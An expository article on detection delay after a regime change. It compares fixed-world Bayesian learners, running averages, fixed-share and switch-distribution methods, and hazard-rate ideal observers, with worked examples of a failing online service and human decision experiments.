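# Detection Delay After a Regime Change: When Accumulated Evidence Slows a Learner and When It Helps

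## How evidence accumulates and what it means to detect a change

Detection delay is the number of observations between a change in an environment and an observer's reaction to it. Quickest change detection is the statistical study of how to keep this delay short. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) traces the subject to factory quality control, where Walter Shewhart and E. S. Page designed charts that raised an alarm when a production process went wrong. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) lists many later applications, including power networks, internet traffic and epidemics.

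When circumstances change, experience that was a good guide becomes a bad one. This is a problem for anything that learns from experience, such as a person who has relied on one supplier for years, a neural network trained on last year's data, or a language-model agent whose tools start to behave differently. Some learners take longer to notice a change the more evidence they gathered before it, but others don't, depending on what they do with that old evidence.

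The running example is a program that repeatedly calls an online service. Each call succeeds or fails independently of the others. At first, 80% of calls succeed. Then something breaks, and only 20% do. The program isn't told about the break, so it can detect it only from the sequence of successes and failures.

A regime is a period during which the process behind the observations stays the same, and a change point is the moment when one regime gives way to the next. The stable period consists of the n₀ observations that the learner makes in the old regime before the change point. The hazard rate, h, is the probability at each step that the regime changes. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) notes that changes are memoryless if the hazard rate is constant. A regime that has lasted a thousand observations is then no more likely to end at the next one than a regime that has lasted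 ten. At h = 0.01, regimes last 100 observations on average. A learner may assume a hazard rate that differs from the true one, and some learners assume a rate of zero.

### Evidence as a sum

Bayes' rule is the rule of probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new data. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

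odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the data if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the data if it is false)

Turing's wartime manuscript *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015) illustrates the rule with a man who may have died of heart failure. One man in five dies of heart failure, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The man died in bed, which multiplies the odds by 8/3. His father died of heart failure, which multiplies them by 12/5, and his bedroom was on the ground floor, which multiplies them by 10. The final odds are 16 to 1 for heart failure. Turing admitted that the medical facts were "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate".

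Code-breaking could involve thousands of such factors, so Turing took logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the unit of evidence is the nat, and the same calculation becomes −1.39 + 0.98 + 0.88 + 2.30 = 2.77 nats. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, is zero when the odds are even. Otherwise, its sign shows which hypothesis is more likely and its size shows how much more likely. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) therefore defines belief as the log-odds.

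Addition works because the probability of several independent observations is the product of their separate probabilities. The observations must be independent under both hypotheses, as Turing pointed out. If one brief network outage causes ten failed calls, treating the failures as independent overstates the evidence for a lasting change.

On this scale, an observation moves a belief by the same distance wherever the belief starts. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online tutorial, notes that the one exception is a hypothesis with a probability of exactly zero, which sits at minus infinity and cannot be moved by any amount of evidence. This matters for any learner that assigns zero probability to change.

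For the service, the two hypotheses are that calls now succeed 20% of the time (the new regime) and that they still succeed 80% of the time (the old one). A failure is four times as likely under the new regime, so it adds ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of evidence for the new regime. A success subtracts the same amount. Seven failures and three successes leave a net of four failures, which add 4 × ln 4 = 5.5 nats and multiply the odds of the new regime by 256.

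### What one observation is worth

Individual calls point in both directions, so the speed of detection depends on the average. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q), is the average log-odds evidence for P over Q that one observation supplies when P is true:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)], with the sum running over the possible outcomes x

After the service breaks, 80% of calls add ln 4 and 20% subtract it, so the average is 0.8 ln 4 − 0.2 ln 4 = 0.6 ln 4, or about 0.83 nats per call. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that start making false statements, also interprets the divergence as the average number of nats that each observation after the change contributes.

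I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, recalls in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that Turing calculated the expected evidence to judge a code-breaking procedure before anyone ran it. Turing also remarked that the expected evidence for a true hypothesis is never negative. So if one of two hypotheses is true, data do not, on average, mislead a learner about which one it is.

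A smaller change is much harder to detect. Suppose the success rate falls from 80% to only 60%. A failure is only twice as probable under the new regime as under the old, and a success is three-quarters as probable.

| Evidence for the new regime, in nats | Drop to 20% | Drop to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| From one failure | +1.39 | +0.69 |
| From one success | −1.39 | −0.29 |
| Average per call after the change, D(new‖old) | +0.83 | +0.105 |
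| Average per call before the change, −D(old‖new) | −0.83 | −0.092 |

After the smaller drop, it takes about eight times as many calls to gather the same evidence. The last two rows show that the running total tends to fall under the old regime and rise under the new one, which Xie and colleagues treat as the basis of detection methods. The two rates, D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P), are equal for the large drop but generally differ. When they differ, a calculation that confuses them will give the wrong delay.

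These are averages, and short runs of data stray from them. The chance that the evidence from ten calls after the change still favours the old regime is about 0.6% for the drop to 20% and about 17% for the drop to 60%. Good called the variance of such totals "disconcertingly large" in the wartime work.

### Delay and false alarms

A false alarm is a declaration of change when none has happened. Detection delay is meaningful only alongside a limit on false alarms, because a detector that raises an alarm at every observation has no delay but is useless. A detector can avoid false alarms entirely by never raising an alarm, but then it misses every change.

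The usual measure of how often a detector gives false alarms is the average run length (ARL), the mean number of observations between false alarms when nothing changes. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, gives the standard industrial figure of about 370, for an alarm that sounds whenever a normally distributed measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its mean. The chance of a false alarm is then 0.0027 per observation. A device that ignored the data and sounded at random with the same probability would also have an ARL of about 370, and it would take about 370 observations on average to sound after any change. A detector is therefore useful only if its delay is much shorter than its ARL.

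A crude rule for the service is to raise an alarm after a certain number of failures in a row. The delays below assume that the last call before the change succeeded, which is the least favourable start.

| Alarm after | ARL | Mean delay, drop to 20% | Mean delay, drop to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failure | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 3 failures in a row | 155 | 4.8 | 24 |
| 5 failures in a row | 3,905 | 10.3 | 161 |

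Requiring five failures instead of one makes false alarms nearly 800 times rarer. It delays detection by nine more calls after the large drop, which most operators would gladly accept, but by almost 160 after the small drop. Better rules exist, but under any rule, reducing false alarms lengthens the delay, and the added delay grows as the change gets smaller.

Xie and colleagues show the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms on a single sequence of noisy measurements whose mean rises from 0 to 0.1 at observation 500, a shift too small to see by eye. An alarm threshold of 2 detects the change after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have been quicker, but it produces a false alarm at observation 112. The 60-observation delay is partly luck, because a shift of this size adds an average of only 0.005 nats of evidence per observation, or 0.3 nats over 60 observations, well short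 of the threshold of 2.

Delay also varies with the date of the change and the noise just before it, so summarizing it in one number requires an average or a worst case. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains why theorists usually choose a worst case: once the ARL has a floor, no procedure has the smallest expected delay for every possible change point. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) sets out the two standard versions. Lorden's takes the worst change point and the worst history before it, while Moshe Pollak's takes the worst change point but averages over the histories in which no alarm has yet sounded. Both versions use one number for all stable periods, whatever their length. If that number is finite, the delay cannot grow without limit as n₀ grows, but whether the delay falls cannot be determined from the number.

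### Alarm, belief and action

People use "detection" for three different events, which can happen at quite different times on the same data. The first is an alarm, which sounds when a statistic crosses a threshold the designer chose. The second is a switch in belief, which happens when the log-odds pass zero. The third is a change in what the learner does.

In Veeravalli and Banerjee's opening example, the alarm sounds when the probability of a change reaches 0.8, a log-odds of 1.39. A change has therefore already become more likely than not before the alarm sounds. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but widen the gap between even odds and the alarm.

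When a learner should act depends on its alternatives. Suppose the program can switch to a backup service, and let p be its current probability that the main service's success rate has dropped from 80% to 20%. The next call to the main service then succeeds with probability 0.8 − 0.6p. If the backup succeeds half the time, the program should switch when p passes 1/2, which is also when a change becomes more likely than not. If the backup succeeds 70% of the time, the program should switch once p passes 1/6, while a change still seems unlikely. If the backup succeeds only 30% of the time, the program should stay with the main service until p passes 5/6.

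A well-designed program would act at those moments, but real systems can be much slower. *Allostatic Control Systems* (2026) describes a controller that adjusts its own target only after the evidence has passed a set of checks. When an underlying rate fell from 35% to 15%, the target did not come near its new ideal value within 1,000 decisions in 94 of 100 runs. A matched controller without the checks could use information that they held back, but it also failed in 81 runs, so the checks probably explain only part of the lag. An observer who saw only the controller's target would have had little sign that the rate had changed.

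A delay measured from an alarm is therefore not directly comparable with one measured from a belief or an action, even for the same change.

### What the stable period might do

During the stable period, evidence for the old regime accumulates at a rate of D(old‖new) per observation. After 100 calls to the healthy service, it totals about 83 nats against a drop to 20% and about 9 nats against a drop to 60%. How the learner tracks evidence determines whether new evidence has to cancel that total before the learner reacts.

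Some learners do have to cancel all the evidence they accumulated before the change. *Many Steps into One* (2026), on language-model agents that reuse stored solutions, considers a running tally that rises with each success, falls with each failure and never resets. The delay is the credit accumulated before the change divided by the net rate at which failures reduce it. Because that credit can grow without limit, the delay has no upper bound. In contrast, the length of the stable period doesn't affect the rule that waits for five failures in a row, since a single success resets its count.

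The type of limit on false alarms can also affect whether the delay depends on when the change comes. Classical detectors operate under an ARL limit, and their worst-case delay does not depend on the time of the change. But an ARL limit permits repeated false alarms. At a rate of 0.0027 per point, the chance of at least one in 1,000 observations without a change is about 93%. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that under a stricter limit, on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, the delay depends on the logarithm of the time of the change. A learner that does not know in advance what normal data look like may even benefit from a long stable period, because it has more data to learn from.

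So the question to ask of each learner is a narrow one: as n₀ grows, does the delay grow, stay the same or shrink?

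## A Bayesian who assumes the world is fixed: predicting the text of a novel

A fixed-world learner is a Bayesian whose hypotheses all describe an environment that never changes. Its detection delay is the number of observations after a change until its belief switches, or until an estimate falls low enough for it to act. This delay grows roughly in proportion to the length of the stable period before the change.

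### How a lead builds up and wears away

Suppose the program that calls an online service considers only two hypotheses: the success rate is permanently 80%, or it is permanently 20%. It starts by considering them equally likely. Neither hypothesis allows the rate to change, so the program gives a call from last year as much weight as the latest one.

On average, the old hypothesis gains D(old‖new) per healthy call and loses D(new‖old) per call after the break, so even odds return once it has lost its whole lead:

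lead at the change point ≈ n₀ × D(old‖new)

delay ≈ n₀ × D(old‖new) / D(new‖old)

After 1,000 healthy calls, the lead over the 20% hypothesis is about 832 nats. The two divergences are equal here, so the program needs about 1,000 calls after the break to return to even odds. If the alternative is a success rate of 60%, the lead is only about 92 nats, but each call after the break removes only 0.105 nats, so the delay is about 875 calls.

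A much larger change therefore hardly shortens the delay. Each call after the break provides stronger evidence of the change, but the evidence that accumulated for the old hypothesis before the break is stronger too. A very large change can even lengthen the delay. If the service falls to a success rate of 1%, each earlier success was 80 times as probable under the old hypothesis as under the new one. The old hypothesis's lead grew by 3.19 nats per call before the break and shrinks by only 1.54 per call after it, so the delay is about 2,070 calls. If the new hypothesis is that calls never succeed, a single success before the break rules it out permanently, and the program never detects the change.

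This argument treats the log-odds as if they moved at a constant speed, when in fact they fluctuate. The optional stopping theorem makes it precise. Subtract the average gain per call from the running total, and the remainder behaves like a fair game, with an expected change of zero at each step. Under mild conditions, which hold here, no rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average if the rule uses only past observations. Applied to the rule "stop when the odds are even again", the theorem gives

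mean delay × D(new‖old) = lead at the change point + mean overshoot

The overshoot is how far past zero the final call moves the log-odds. It cannot be negative, so the simple formula, the lead divided by D(new‖old), is a lower bound on the mean delay. The bound is tight because the overshoot also cannot exceed the evidence from one failure, which adds at most 1.7 calls to the mean delay after the drop to 20% and 6.6 calls after the drop to 60%.

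Individual runs can fall below it. With n₀ = 1,000, the standard deviation of the delay is about 60 calls for the drop to 20% and about 180 for the drop to 60%, so a delay of 700 calls after the drop to 60% would not be unusual.

The choice of threshold makes little difference to the delay when the lead is this large. Depending on the quality of its backup service, the program might switch at any probability between 1/6 and 5/6. Those two thresholds are 3.2 nats apart, which changes a delay of a thousand calls by about four calls.

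### When the size of the change matters

Many programs keep a running success rate and act when it falls below some limit, c, instead of comparing hypotheses. This is nearly the same as Bayesian reasoning. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2018) points out that the smoothed success rate (successes + 1) / (calls + 2) equals the prediction of a Bayesian who initially considers every fixed success rate equally likely. A program that averages its whole history is therefore also a fixed-world learner, with a continuous range of hypotheses instead of two.

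If the true success rate is p₀ for n₀ calls and then p₁ for m calls, the expected average is (n₀p₀ + mp₁) / (n₀ + m). Setting this equal to c and solving for m gives

delay ≈ n₀ × (p₀ − c) / (c − p₁)

The delay is again proportional to n₀, but now it also depends strongly on the size of the change. With a limit of 70%, the averaging program acts after about 200 calls if the service's success rate drops to 20%, and after about 1,000 if it drops to 60%. If the new rate is above the limit, the program may never act.

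| Success rate falls from 80%, after 1,000 calls | Two hypotheses: calls until even odds | Running average: calls until it reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|
| to 60% | 875 | 1,000 |
| to 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| to 1% | 2,070 | 145 |

The two columns differ because the programs use different thresholds. For the program with two hypotheses, the log-odds depend only on how many calls have succeeded and failed, so even odds correspond to a particular overall success rate. That rate is about 71% when the alternative is 60%, 50% when the alternative is 20%, and 27% when the alternative is 1%. The more extreme the alternative, the further the overall success rate has to fall to reach even odds, whereas the other program's limit is 70% in every case.

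Averaging has its own drawback. When the program acts after the drop to 20%, its estimate is 70%, a success rate the service has never had, because the average includes calls from both before and after the drop. Another 800 calls would lower the estimate only to 50%.

A different way of writing the average shows why it moves so slowly:

new estimate = old estimate + (1/n) × (latest outcome − old estimate)

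The factor 1/n is a learning rate, the fraction of each prediction error that the program adds to its estimate. It is 1 for the first call and 0.001 for the thousandth. If the success rate is constant, this schedule is sensible because the estimate becomes steadily more accurate. After 1,000 calls, the estimate's standard deviation is about 1.3 percentage points.

A program with a constant learning rate of 0.01 would forget old calls at a steady pace. Its average estimate would reach 70% about 18 calls after the drop to 20%, or 69 calls after the drop to 60%, however long the stable period had been. But its estimate would never settle, and would keep a standard deviation of about 2.8 percentage points. (Some bandit algorithms, which choose between options with unknown rewards, keep full-history averages and have the same weakness.)

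The same trade-off appears in less tidy problems, such as tracking the hidden structure of a changing network. *Online Learning for Autoregressive Multilayer Stochastic Block Models under Stationarity and Non-Stationarity* (2026) reports simulations of this task, with 50 repetitions of each scenario. An estimator that used its full history responded slowly to regime changes and made large errors after them. Versions that used only a fixed number of recent observations responded faster, but did well only if that number suited the length of the regimes. An adaptive version, which shortened its window after abrupt changes and lengthened it in calm periods, typically did better than the fixed windows in the final stable phase.

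Exact Bayesian updating does not discard old data in this way. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) proves, under stated assumptions, that a learner using it does not forget, in the technical sense that its predictions stay the same on average if it updates on data drawn from those predictions. This is useful in a fixed world, but it also means that when the world changes, only new evidence will remove the lead built up before the change.

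### The catch-up phenomenon

The same arithmetic applies at a much larger scale in an experiment by van Erven and colleagues, who used two models to predict Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The simpler model, a first-order Markov chain, predicts each character from the one before it, while the more complex second-order chain uses the previous two. Both start with no knowledge of English and learn the frequencies as the book goes on.

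Each model's penalty for a character is −log₂ of the probability it had given that character, measured in bits (one bit is about 0.69 nats). If the two models have equal prior probability, the difference between their total penalties equals the log-odds between them.

Bayesian model averaging combines the two models' predictions, weighting each model by its current probability. The simpler model predicts better over roughly the first 100,000 characters and builds a lead of about 40,000 bits. The more complex model predicts better after that, but it doesn't close the gap until near character 310,000. For the 210,000 characters in between, the average follows the simpler model even though the more complex one predicts better.

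The proportional law fits these figures if average rates replace the divergences. The simpler model built its lead at about 0.4 bits per character and lost it at about 0.19, so the delay was a little over twice as long as the period before it.

However, the regime stays the same throughout Wilde's book, and only the model that predicts the text better changes at character 100,000. The second-order chain has far more to learn, so it predicts worse at first and better later. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2011), a version of the same paper, reports a similar test on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. That book uses 84 distinct symbols, so the first-order chain has 6,972 free parameters and the second-order chain has 585,648. The first-order chain led by about 7,200 bits after 26,000 characters, and the second-order chain caught up near character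 58,000.

These tests isolate the cause of the delay, but they don't measure how fast a Bayesian notices a changed environment. As van Erven and colleagues explain, the posterior depends on the simpler model's accumulated lead, even after the other model starts predicting better. A change in the environment would make that lead shrink in the same way, and it would take just as long to disappear.

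The effect can occur even when the models differ by only one parameter. In van Erven and colleagues' smallest example, one model assumes that a set of noisy measurements has a mean of zero, while the other estimates the mean. If the true mean is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, estimating the mean gives better predictions after 100 measurements. Their approximate formula implies that model averaging keeps giving more weight to the zero-mean model until about 650 measurements.

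With two models of equal prior probability, the total penalty for model averaging is never more than one bit above that of the better model, and this bound held on both novels. But neither model was better throughout, and a method that switched at the right moment would have saved about 40,000 bits on *Dorian Gray*.

### Allowing for a switch

Researchers in online prediction had already studied this problem for environments that do change. They call each predictor an "expert", and the learner gives each expert a weight. Hu (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share*, writes that under purely multiplicative updates such as Bayes' rule, the weights can become "excessively committed to a regime that has already ended".

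Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced the standard repair, the fixed-share rule. After each observation, the learner updates the weights as usual and rescales them to add up to 1. It then takes a fixed fraction ρ of the total weight and divides it equally among all N experts:

new weight = (1 − ρ) × updated weight + ρ/N

According to the lecture notes *Fixed Share Forecaster* (2013), no weight can now fall below ρ/N, so a rejected expert can recover quickly. With two hypotheses about the service and ρ = 0.01, the weight of the 20% hypothesis never falls below 0.5%. The old hypothesis can then lead by at most 5.3 nats, however long the stable period lasted. Canceling that lead takes about 6 calls after the drop to 20% and about 50 after the drop to 60%.

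Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* derives fixed share from Bayes' rule, so the method is not an ad hoc correction to the rule. The derivation uses a prior in which the best expert changes with a constant probability at each step (a constant hazard rate). The learner still uses all its evidence but no longer assumes that the same expert will always be best.

The rule also needs little computation, since it keeps only one weight per expert. Herbster and Warmuth compared their algorithms with the best sequence of experts chosen in hindsight with a limited number of switches. When the loss on each trial is at most one, the extra loss of one of their algorithms depends on the number of experts, the number of switches and the loss of that best sequence, but not on the number of trials.

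The switch distribution, which van Erven and colleagues proposed for the catch-up problem, is a closely related method. It is a Bayesian mixture over sequences of models, such as "the first-order chain up to character 100,000, then the second-order chain". The prior gives some probability to every number of switches and every position for them. Ordinary model averaging is the special case in which the prior allows no switches.

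The prior used for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* gives half the probability to never switching, a quarter to one switch, an eighth to two, and so on. The probability of a switch at position t is proportional to 1/(t(t − 1)). Under this prior, the sequence that changes from the first-order to the second-order chain at character 26,000 has a probability of about 2⁻³³. Encoding the switch therefore takes only about 33 bits, while switching saves about 7,200, so the switch distribution starts to follow the second-order chain almost as soon as that chain predicts better.

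The same prior can be applied to the service. Compared with "always 80%", the sequence "80%, then 20% from the call after the stable period" starts with a handicap of about ln(4n₀²) nats. Everything before the change point cancels out, because both sequences make the same predictions there. So the delay is roughly

delay ≈ (2 ln n₀ + 1.4) / D(new‖old)

| Approximate delay in calls | n₀ = 1,000 | n₀ = 100,000 |
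|---|---|---|
| Two fixed hypotheses, drop to 20% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Switch prior, drop to 20% | 18 | 29 |
| Two fixed hypotheses, drop to 60% | 875 | 87,500 |
| Switch prior, drop to 60% | 145 | 233 |

With this prior, a stable period a hundred times as long makes the delay only about 60% longer. The size of the change also matters again, because a larger change supplies more evidence per call and no longer means a larger lead to overcome.

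The delay still grows with the logarithm of n₀, because the switch prior makes a new switch less and less likely as time passes. Under fixed share, the delay has a ceiling. Van Erven and colleagues wanted the probability of a switch to fall because they designed their method for data from a fixed source, where one model may eventually be best for good. They prove that, under broad conditions, the method settles on the true model if that model is among the candidates. Fixed share never settles completely, because its probability of a switch does not fall. This difference is a reason to prefer fixed share for a service that may break at any time and the switch distribution for a novel.

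With the prior above, the total penalty of the switch distribution is at most one bit more than that of model averaging, so allowing for switches does little harm when none are needed. Van Erven and colleagues also tested the switch distribution on simulated data from a cubic curve with added noise, in 200 runs of up to 1,000 observations. Standard Bayesian selection needed more data on average than the switch distribution to recognize that the curve was cubic. Total losses were only about 20 bits, but the gap between the two methods was larger when the true curve was a step function, which no polynomial fits exactly.

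Both ideas have been used with neural networks. Blier, Wolinski and Ollivier (2018), in *Learning with Random Learning Rates*, trained networks with several copies of the final layer, each with its own learning rate, and used the switch distribution to weight the copies. They chose it partly because it responds quickly when the relative performance of models changes. Their networks performed close to ones with a carefully tuned learning rate, though those comparisons don't measure how much the weighting method contributed.

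Hu keeps the share rule but uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to set how much weight to redistribute after each round and to which experts. Across seven kinds of simulated changing environment, this version had the lowest average loss relative to the best switching sequence. Part of the gain may come from choosing which experts receive the redistributed weight. In Hu's bound on the loss, a switch adds less to the bound if the next good expert has already received a large part of that weight.

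### Was the prior simply wrong?

Some Bayesians dismissed the catch-up phenomenon as "garbage in, garbage out" when van Erven and colleagues showed it to them. On this view, if model averaging performs badly, the models or the prior were wrong, and the statistician should find better ones instead of changing the method.

A bound on probability ratios supports this objection. Let p and q be two ways of assigning probabilities to a whole sequence of data. If p is correct, the average value of q/p is at most 1, so the chance that q beats p by k bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ. On *Dorian Gray*, the switch distribution beat model averaging by about 40,000 bits. Someone who believed the model-averaging prior would have given a margin that large a probability of at most 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰.

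The program with two fixed hypotheses is in a similar position. After 1,000 healthy calls and 1,000 broken ones, it is back to even odds between success rates of 80% and 20%. Both hypotheses fit the record badly, since the overall rate is 50%. A hypothesis that included a break after call 1,000 would have a log-likelihood about 832 nats higher than either, but the program gave that hypothesis a prior probability of zero.

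Van Erven and colleagues agree that anyone who can find a better model should use it. But they reply that correct priors may be impossible to obtain in practice and that people work with wrong models all the time. A "hurried practitioner" must make the best use of the models at hand, and the switch distribution does this better than model averaging. In the 2011 version they concede that a subjective Bayesian should not be surprised by the poor results. They add that more flexible priors often work well, but some perform badly, and it is often far from clear which to choose.

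The objection seems right that Bayes' rule itself doesn't cause the proportional delay, since fixed share and the switch distribution both follow from that rule with different priors. But van Erven and colleagues have the better case about what to do. A designer who is unsure whether a switch will be needed risks one bit by allowing for it, and may lose tens of thousands of bits by ruling it out.

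The statisticians Christian Robert and Nicolas Chopin raised a more specific objection to the switch distribution, which Robert posted on his blog (Xi'an, in *Catching up faster by switching sooner*). Every model in the switch distribution learns from all the past data, including stretches that it plays no role in predicting. Robert and Chopin would prefer a true change-point model, which assigns each stretch of data to the model responsible for it.

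Learning from the entire past helps when predicting a novel in a consistent style, but it can be a serious problem after a real change of regime. Suppose the program switches between several ways of estimating the success rate, each of which averages over every call so far. It may quickly move its weight to the best of them, but after 1,000 healthy calls and 20 broken ones, even the best full-history average is still close to 79%. Changing the weights removes the delay in choosing between predictors, but the predictors themselves will still adapt slowly unless the program lets them discard, or at least discount, what they learned before the break.

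## An observer who expects change: the ideal rule and how people compare

An observer who knows the world can change can never be completely sure of its present state. The online service may have broken since the last call, even if it looked healthy then, and the observer must allow for this before interpreting the next result. Glaze and colleagues expressed this idea as a rule for updating the log-odds between two regimes. The rule limits how much old evidence can count, so the detection delay no longer grows in proportion to the length of the stable period.

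### The update rule, step by step

Let L be the log-odds that the service is healthy rather than broken, with success rates of 80% and 20% as before. A broken service can now also recover, and the hazard rate h is the same in both directions.

Before the next call, the observer adjusts its belief for the chance of a switch. The service is healthy now if it was healthy and stayed that way, or if it was broken and has recovered. If the probability of health was p after the last call, it is now (1 − h)p + h(1 − p). Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments*, write the same step in log-odds:

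ψ(L) = ln { [(1 − h)eᴸ + h] / [heᴸ + (1 − h)] }

The observer then makes the call and adds its evidence in the usual way:

new L = ψ(L) + evidence from the call

Successes now count as positive evidence, because L measures the odds that the service is healthy. The only new part is the function ψ, which has these values when h = 0.01:

| Log-odds after the last call | Log-odds before the next call |
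|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 2.82 |
| 5 | 4.08 |
| 10 | 4.59 |
| 832 | 4.60 |

A weak belief loses only a fraction 2h of its size. A strong belief shrinks to a limit of ln((1 − h)/h), which depends only on the hazard rate and is about 4.6 nats here. Even an observer who was certain that the service was healthy a moment ago can give odds of only 99 to 1 that it is healthy now. The last row shows the lead that the fixed-world program built up over 1,000 healthy calls. This rule would erase nearly all of it in one step.

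If h = 0, ψ leaves L unchanged and the observer becomes a fixed-world learner. If h = 0.5, the last state gives no information about the next one, so ψ is always zero and only the latest call affects the observer's belief. With two hypotheses, the rule is identical to the fixed-share rule with ρ = 2h, although Glaze and colleagues derived it to describe decisions by people and animals.

### How long the belief takes to turn

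After the drop to 20%, each call provides an average of 0.83 nats of evidence against the old regime. Starting from the limit of 4.6 nats, the observer begins to favor the new regime after 4.6 / 0.83 = 5.5 calls, or roughly six.

The figure is approximate because it ignores the leak, the small loss that ψ imposes at every step. The leak keeps the belief below the limit during the stable period and helps lower it afterwards. Applying the rule exactly gives a mean delay between four and five calls after a run of successes. Three failures in a row always reverse the belief, whether the service has been healthy for twenty calls or twenty thousand.

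The leak matters much more after the drop to 60%. Healthy calls then supply only 0.09 nats each on average, and the leak cancels this gain once the log-odds reach about 2.3, half the limit. The simple formula predicts a delay of 44 calls, but including the leak reduces the prediction to about 17, ignoring random fluctuations. The drawback is that four failures in a row would overturn a belief of 2.3 nats, and a healthy service produces such a run by chance about once in 780 calls.

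Each tenfold reduction in h raises the limit by 2.3 nats, which adds about 3 calls to the delay after the drop to 20% and 22 after the drop to 60%. Kilpatrick and colleagues point out that an ideal observer in a slowly changing environment assumes changes are rare, so it adapts slowly when one comes. Over many regimes, an observer that adapted faster would make more mistakes.

A leaky accumulator, a simpler rule common in psychology, multiplies the log-odds by a fixed fraction before adding each new piece of evidence. Its belief also stops growing, but at a level proportional to the strength of the evidence. Stronger evidence makes the belief fall faster after a change but also makes it start from a higher level, so the delay stays the same. With a leak of 2% per call, the belief would take about 34 calls to turn after the drop to 20%, several times as long as under the ideal rule. Glaze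 and colleagues found that a well-chosen leak closely approximates the ideal rule when evidence is weak, but full accumulation up to a fixed limit approximates it better when evidence is strong.

### Learning how often the world changes

So far the observer has known the hazard rate, but a real observer usually has to estimate it from the same data. A long quiet period is then also evidence that changes are rare.

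Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments*, worked out the ideal observer for this case. Suppose first that the observer could see every change. If it initially considers all hazard rates from 0 to 1 equally likely, and has seen a changes in n₀ observations, its estimate is

estimated h = (a + 1) / (n₀ + 1)

After n₀ observations without a change, the estimate is 1/(n₀ + 1). Putting this into the formula for the limit gives exactly ln n₀, so

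delay ≈ ln n₀ / D(new‖old)

The delay now grows with the stable period again, but only with its logarithm.

In reality the observer can't see the changes, so it doesn't know a, the number of changes so far. Radillo and colleagues' observer keeps a probability for every combination of the current state and the number of changes. At each step, some probability moves from "healthy, with a changes" to "broken, with a + 1 changes", and some moves from "broken, with a changes" to "healthy, with a + 1 changes". The amount that moves depends on the hazard rate estimated for that number of changes. The observer then uses the new observation to reweight all the combinations. To decide whether the service is healthy, it adds up the probabilities of all the healthy combinations.

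To check the formula against this full calculation, we can compare how many consecutive failures each requires to reverse the belief after an unbroken run of successes. After 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 successes, the full calculation requires 5, 7 and 8 failures, while the formula predicts 5, 7 and 9. The formula's last figure is slightly too high because it ignores the leak and assumes that the observer knows when the change happened. The full calculation adds up the evidence for every possible date of the change.

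For ordinary data with a mixture of successes and failures, the simple formula and an estimate that includes the leak compare as follows:

| Stable period | Drop to 20%: ln n₀ / D | Drop to 20%: with leak | Drop to 60%: ln n₀ / D | Drop to 60%: with leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 calls | 8.3 | about 8 | 66 | about 37 |
| 100,000 calls | 13.8 | about 13 | 110 | about 81 |

The estimates with the leak treat the hazard rate as 1/n₀, and those for the smaller drop ignore random fluctuations. For the smaller drop, the formula's delays are much too long, but they grow by the right amount, since a stable period a hundred times as long adds about 44 calls in both columns. These delays are shorter than those of the switch prior, whose formula has 2 ln n₀ where this one has ln n₀.

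The approximation depends on the observer being able to tell that nothing has changed. If each observation is very noisy, a quiet period looks much like one with several brief changes, and the estimated hazard rate stays uncertain. Radillo and colleagues conjecture that some of this uncertainty remains even after unlimited data. In their simulations with a true hazard rate of 0.05, an observer that learned the rate improved more slowly than one that assumed a fixed rate, but gradually approached the accuracy of an observer that knew the true rate. An observer that wrongly assumed 0.03 did almost as well as one with the correct value, so a modest error in the hazard rate may reduce accuracy only slightly.

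Seeing earlier changes also keeps the observer from becoming too confident. Suppose the service switched ten times in its first 1,000 calls, and the program identified every switch. The estimated hazard rate is about 0.011 and the limit is 4.5 nats. Another 1,000 calls without a change would halve the estimate and raise the limit to 5.2 nats, adding less than one call to the delay after a drop to 20%. By contrast, a program that has never seen a change bases its entire estimate on the length of the quiet period.

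### Do people follow the rule?

Glaze and colleagues tested their rule on people in two experiments with very different timescales. In the first, 48 people saw two triangles on a screen. On each trial, a star appeared at a random distance from the triangle that was its source, and the person had to say which triangle that was. The source switched between trials at a hazard rate that stayed constant for 1,000 trials and then changed. The rate had seven possible values, from 0.05 to 0.95. People knew from the instructions that the triangles would take turns as the source, but they were not given the rates.

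In the second experiment, 13 people watched a cloud of moving dots for 5 to 10 seconds and reported its direction at the end. The direction reversed at random, on average once every 10 seconds in one session and twice a second in the other. In most trials only a small share of the dots moved together, so the direction was hard to see.

The ideal rule predicts that people who expect few changes will do badly just after one and well the rest of the time, provided the evidence is weak. Both experiments found this pattern:

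| Correct answers when evidence was weak | Just after a change | At other times |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles, low hazard rates | 50% | 81% |
| Triangles, high hazard rates | 74% | 57% |
| Dots, one reversal per 10 seconds | 7% | 84% |
| Dots, two reversals per second | 40% | 70% |

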